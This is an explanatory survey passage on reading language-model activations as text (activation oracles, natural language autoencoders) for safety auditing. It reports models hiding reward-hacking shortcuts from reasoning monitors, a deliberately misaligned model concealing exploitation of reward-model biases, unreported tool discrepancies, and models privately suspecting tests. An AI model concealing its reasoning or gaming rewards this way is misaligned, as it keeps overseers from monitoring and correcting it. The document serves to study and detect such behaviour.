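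The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

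If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the model only by reading its reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and concluded that the model was behaving better.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, although the comparison includes only two runs.

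The reward used by Cheah and colleagues also applies to what a model says, but it counts leaving out a real influence as an error. This is possible only because the researchers inserted the influence themselves and could check its effect. Developers cannot check explanations this way when nobody planted the influence, which is one reason researchers have also tried to read a model's activations directly.

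## Translating a network's internal activations into text, 2024 to 2026

We could look at a language model's activations to learn why it turned the delivery robot back, instead of relying on its own account. An activation is the list of numbers a neural network computes at one layer for one piece of its input. The decision to turn back has to pass through these numbers, whatever the model writes about it afterwards.

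### Numbers without labels

A template can turn 0.3 in the robot's log into "the gap was 0.3 m wide" because the column is headed "gap beside obstacle". An activation is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers, and information about the gap may be spread over many of them.

Nobody knows the right sentence for an activation, so researchers also have no reference sentences to train a translator on or compare its output with. Earlier studies had reference explanations because Frogger players could say why they had moved, and Das and colleagues knew why their kitchen robot had failed, having caused the failure themselves.

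Older methods describe an activation using a fixed set of words or learned components. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a list of likely next words. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a weighted sum of learned components, and a person or another model then has to work out what each component stands for. Patchscopes and SelfIE produce sentences by inserting the activation into a language model's prompt, without training that model to read it.

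### Questions with known answers

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations. The researchers start from conversations whose hidden instructions they know, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. They record the first model's activations during the conversation, insert them into the second model's prompt and ask about the assistant's tone. Since they know the instruction, they know the right answer and can train the second model to give it.

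In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this training to produce models that can answer any question about an activation. They used about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Example question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | The instruction |
| Classification | Is this sentiment positive? | Labels from seven existing datasets |
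| Missing text | What were the previous ten tokens (words or parts of words)? | The original text |

The third task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with some extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the program adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

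h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars denote the length of a vector, which is a list of numbers treated as an arrow. Dividing v by ‖v‖ and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h, so the oracle can accept activations of very different sizes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets that did not appear in the prompt. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Another model secretly followed coded instructions, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four such tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every rival method, including methods that only question the model, even though the oracles had trained only on the original models, not the versions with secrets.

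The oracle was right only 21% of the time, and its training did not teach it to express doubt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by 10%. One oracle received activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks and gave an unrelated reason about memorable brand names.

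The question can also suggest an answer. If we ask whether the delivery robot's model represents the corridor as blocked, an oracle might answer yes because a blocked corridor is a likely reason for asking. An investigator who doesn't know why the robot turned back may not think to ask about the corridor.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to train a translator without questions or reference sentences. If a text describes an activation well, a second network should be able to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two modified copies of the model under study, and training repeats four steps.

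1. Run the original model on some text and record an activation h from a middle or late layer.
2. Put h in place of one token in the verbaliser's prompt. The verbaliser, the first copy, writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
3. Give only z to the reconstructor, the second copy, which has just the layers up to the one that produced h. It outputs its estimate of the activation, AR(z).
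4. Measure the distance between h and AR(z). Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small distances.

Together, the two networks minimise the average squared distance

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions. To make results comparable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

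FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs this average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and h̄, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Training from scratch failed because the verbaliser had never been trained on activations in place of words, so it produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read text snippets and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model,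 going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 processors.

Because of the warm start, the descriptions keep the style of Claude's summaries throughout training. Those summaries were guesses about what a model might be processing, and imitating them may be why a description sounds like a report of thoughts.

### A good score with a bad description

The reward depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers, so the text in between doesn't have to be readable or true.

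The verbaliser's text can mislead a reader even when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation accurately. For example, if the verbaliser wrote "giraffe" whenever the activation represented a blocked corridor, the reconstructor could be trained to map that word back to the right activation, but a building manager reading the text would not learn that the corridor was blocked. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for large changes in the verbaliser's writing now discourage this.

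To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on word order or exact phrasing, but it would not catch a code like the giraffe example, which survives translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead replaces the reconstructor with one that was not trained alongside the verbaliser. If a description works only with the original reconstructor, the two networks have developed a private code.

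The verbaliser could also help the reconstructor by copying the text that the original model was reading. NLA descriptions sometimes quote this text, but they are under 500 tokens long, and many of the input texts are too long to copy in full.

Even a text in plain English can identify an activation without explaining it, just as a postcode identifies a street without describing it. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction. An FVE of 0.7 shows that a description carries a lot of information about the activation, but not that each of its sentences is correct.

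### What the descriptions get wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the descriptions made false claims about the input text, which they call confabulations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, extract the claims from each description and check them against the text. False claims were common, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training.

Broad claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser correctly identified the subject but also named a source that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims, like this one, were related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

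The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. This helps explain why training doesn't remove confabulations. Naming the wrong source from the right period of Korean history still helps the reconstructor approximate the activation. The effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

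All these checks concern the input text. A claim such as "the model is planning to turn back" can't be checked against that text, so researchers have to test it by experiment. Nobody knows whether such claims are false more or less often than claims about the input.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

One experiment used a couplet about a man who sees a carrot and has "to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this reflected a plan.

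They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and the researchers took the difference Δ between them. They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the push, so α = 0.5 means a push half as long as the activation. At 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

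Changing what the text said about the rhyme changed the rhyme, which is better evidence than the description alone. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may have made that word more likely without altering a plan. The same description also included an invented line about a white jacket, so a successful test of one claim does not show that the others are true.

A second experiment avoided the problem with the word "mouse". The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after telling it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model with the difference. This made it give odd numbers more often than random steering of the same kind did. The edit did not name the desired answer,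 so it must have affected something before the choice of number. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

### Russian answers and a wrong sum

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions likewise repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming answer and hardly any other foreign language.

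This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language, perhaps from faulty training examples. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. The faulty data make the descriptions much more credible, though descriptions that were wrong about the model's guesses could also have led to this discovery.

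In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. A log would have shown only that the two numbers differed, but according to the NLA descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and used that answer instead. The descriptions referred to deception only as the model gave its final answer, so the researchers saw no sign that it had planned to deceive the user. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network influence an output, confirmed that the earlier answer had more effect than the tool's result.

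### Suspicions the model does not write down

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Developers can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but the model may internally represent a situation as a test without mentioning it there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of a model's responses, generated a description for each token, and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation.

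Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports how often the descriptions showed signs that a model was aware of being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while programming, they did so 16% of the time, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and below 1% for real conversations.

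The model's actual suspicion can't be observed directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered it or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within chance. The measure is therefore useful for comparing situations, but the 16% figure does not estimate how suspicious the model was. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than simply reading the model's words did, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long.

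### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who does not know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. The aim was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates a language model's answers during training. The model had been trained on invented documents about a study of 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. It had learned to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

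The investigator, another language model, succeeded if it found the common cause of the odd behaviour. Noticing the chocolate was not enough. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for reading activations. Typically, it asked for a recipe, found chocolate in it and then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

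The investigator still fails more than five times out of six, so it needs other tools as well. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the investigator found. When the investigator could search the documents that contained the invented study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since the text from NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

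The source of the winning descriptions is also in some doubt, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model and its own weights therefore contained the invented study. When it mentioned reward models, it may have decoded this from the activation, or it may have recognised the chocolate and filled in the rest from its weights. Either would help the investigator, but only decoding would count as translating the activation.

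### Whose knowledge is it?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) questioned whether earlier methods reveal privileged information, which they define as information available from a model's internal activity but not from its inputs and outputs. A verbaliser can answer correctly without such information by recovering the input text from the activation and then using its own knowledge.

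They first repeated tests from earlier work, in which the original model reads a text about, say, a country and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. They compared two verbalisers with an ordinary model that received the text and the question but no activations.

| Model | Text only | Trained verbaliser (LatentQA) | Untrained verbaliser (Patchscopes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
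| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

Access to the activations did not help on average, so these tests can't show that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues then trained a network to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations and had an ordinary model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. That model matched or beat the trained verbaliser on four of the six kinds of question.

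A stricter test used a model trained on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. The verbaliser had no access to the biographies, so it could answer questions about these people only from the model's activations. In the version where the names and tastes were all made up, both methods scored 0% on every question.

Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that the verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the model under study had not. A faithful translation should now contain none of these facts, but the verbalisers gave the "right" answer between 12% and 50% of the time. They had learned at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so guessing may account for part of this, but they were still describing facts that the model had never learned. If the delivery robot's verbaliser had learned that carts often block corridors, it could mention a cart because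 the activation represented a corridor.

These experiments predate NLAs, so they did not test them. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five tests they used to track whether descriptions became more informative. Those tests can compare NLAs with each other, but they can't show whether an NLA extracts any information that isn't in the text.

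### The same text, different models

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on a new set of invented people, whose tastes were shuffled so that their names gave no clue to them. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so this gain suggests that they read something from the activations. But the models under study answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so asking was far more reliable here than reading the activations.

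*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides a cleaner test by applying one NLA to three versions of the same model, each of which hides a different secret word. All three read the same prompt, but the descriptions differ according to the secret. Recovering the prompt cannot explain these differences, and the verbaliser had not learned the secrets in training, because it trained only on the original model.

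Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, use the same idea more directly. They run the original model and an altered version on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

Δ = h (altered model) − h (original model)

The subtraction removes whatever the two models represent in the same way, which should include much of the input text. The verbaliser then describes Δ, which mainly reflects what the extra training changed.

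This makes sense only if adding and subtracting activations changes the verbaliser's description accordingly. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. For example, they subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and added the one for "woman", which should give a description that mentions "queen". Across four models and about 30,000 combinations, the descriptions contained the expected word 80 to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the closest input word alone never led to the expected answer, the rate was still 77 to 82%.

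When given differences between models, the method recovered the secret word for most of the altered models. Further training on differences improved the results, even for altered models left out of that training. The most informative activations came from before the user's message, so an auditor may not need to guess which question would expose the secret. The method did less well at detecting models trained on harmful material, such as bad medical advice. It did better than a method that only questioned the model, but worse than the best methods for comparing activations.

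These replies rule out the strongest form of the objection, that a verbaliser only repeats its input. They do not show how much of any particular description comes from the activation. Also, most of the altered models had one conspicuous secret, which is probably easier to find than the many small changes that ordinary training makes.

### Present in the activation or used in the decision

Even a perfect translation of an activation could give the wrong reason for an action. The delivery robot's model receives the battery level as one of its inputs, so its activations may well encode that the battery has fallen to 33%. A verbaliser that reported this would be describing the activation correctly, even if the battery level had nothing to do with the robot's decision to turn back.

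An NLA describes what one activation contains at one moment, but not how the model uses it. Steering can help to show how. For the robot, a researcher could edit the description to say that the corridor is clear, push the activation in that direction and see whether the robot drives on, then repeat the test with a description that says the battery is full. The rabbit and reward experiments were tests of this kind, but they only partly succeeded, so they don't settle whether the model used the information. A failed push may mean that the information was irrelevant, that the reconstructor rebuilt it badly or that it mattered at another layer.

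### In use at the end of 2026

Demand for such tools has grown because models do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey writes that concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from a complete account of how networks work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of what led a model to act as it did in real incidents.

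Researchers also study whether outsiders can use the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares NLAs, activation oracles and the logit lens by giving their output to monitors that read text. In its audits, Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and tries to confirm those themes by other methods.

Cost limits how much of a transcript an investigator can translate. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a transcript of that length roughly the practical limit. An agent that works for hours can produce a much longer one, so an investigator has to choose which moments to translate and may miss the moment when the agent made its decision.
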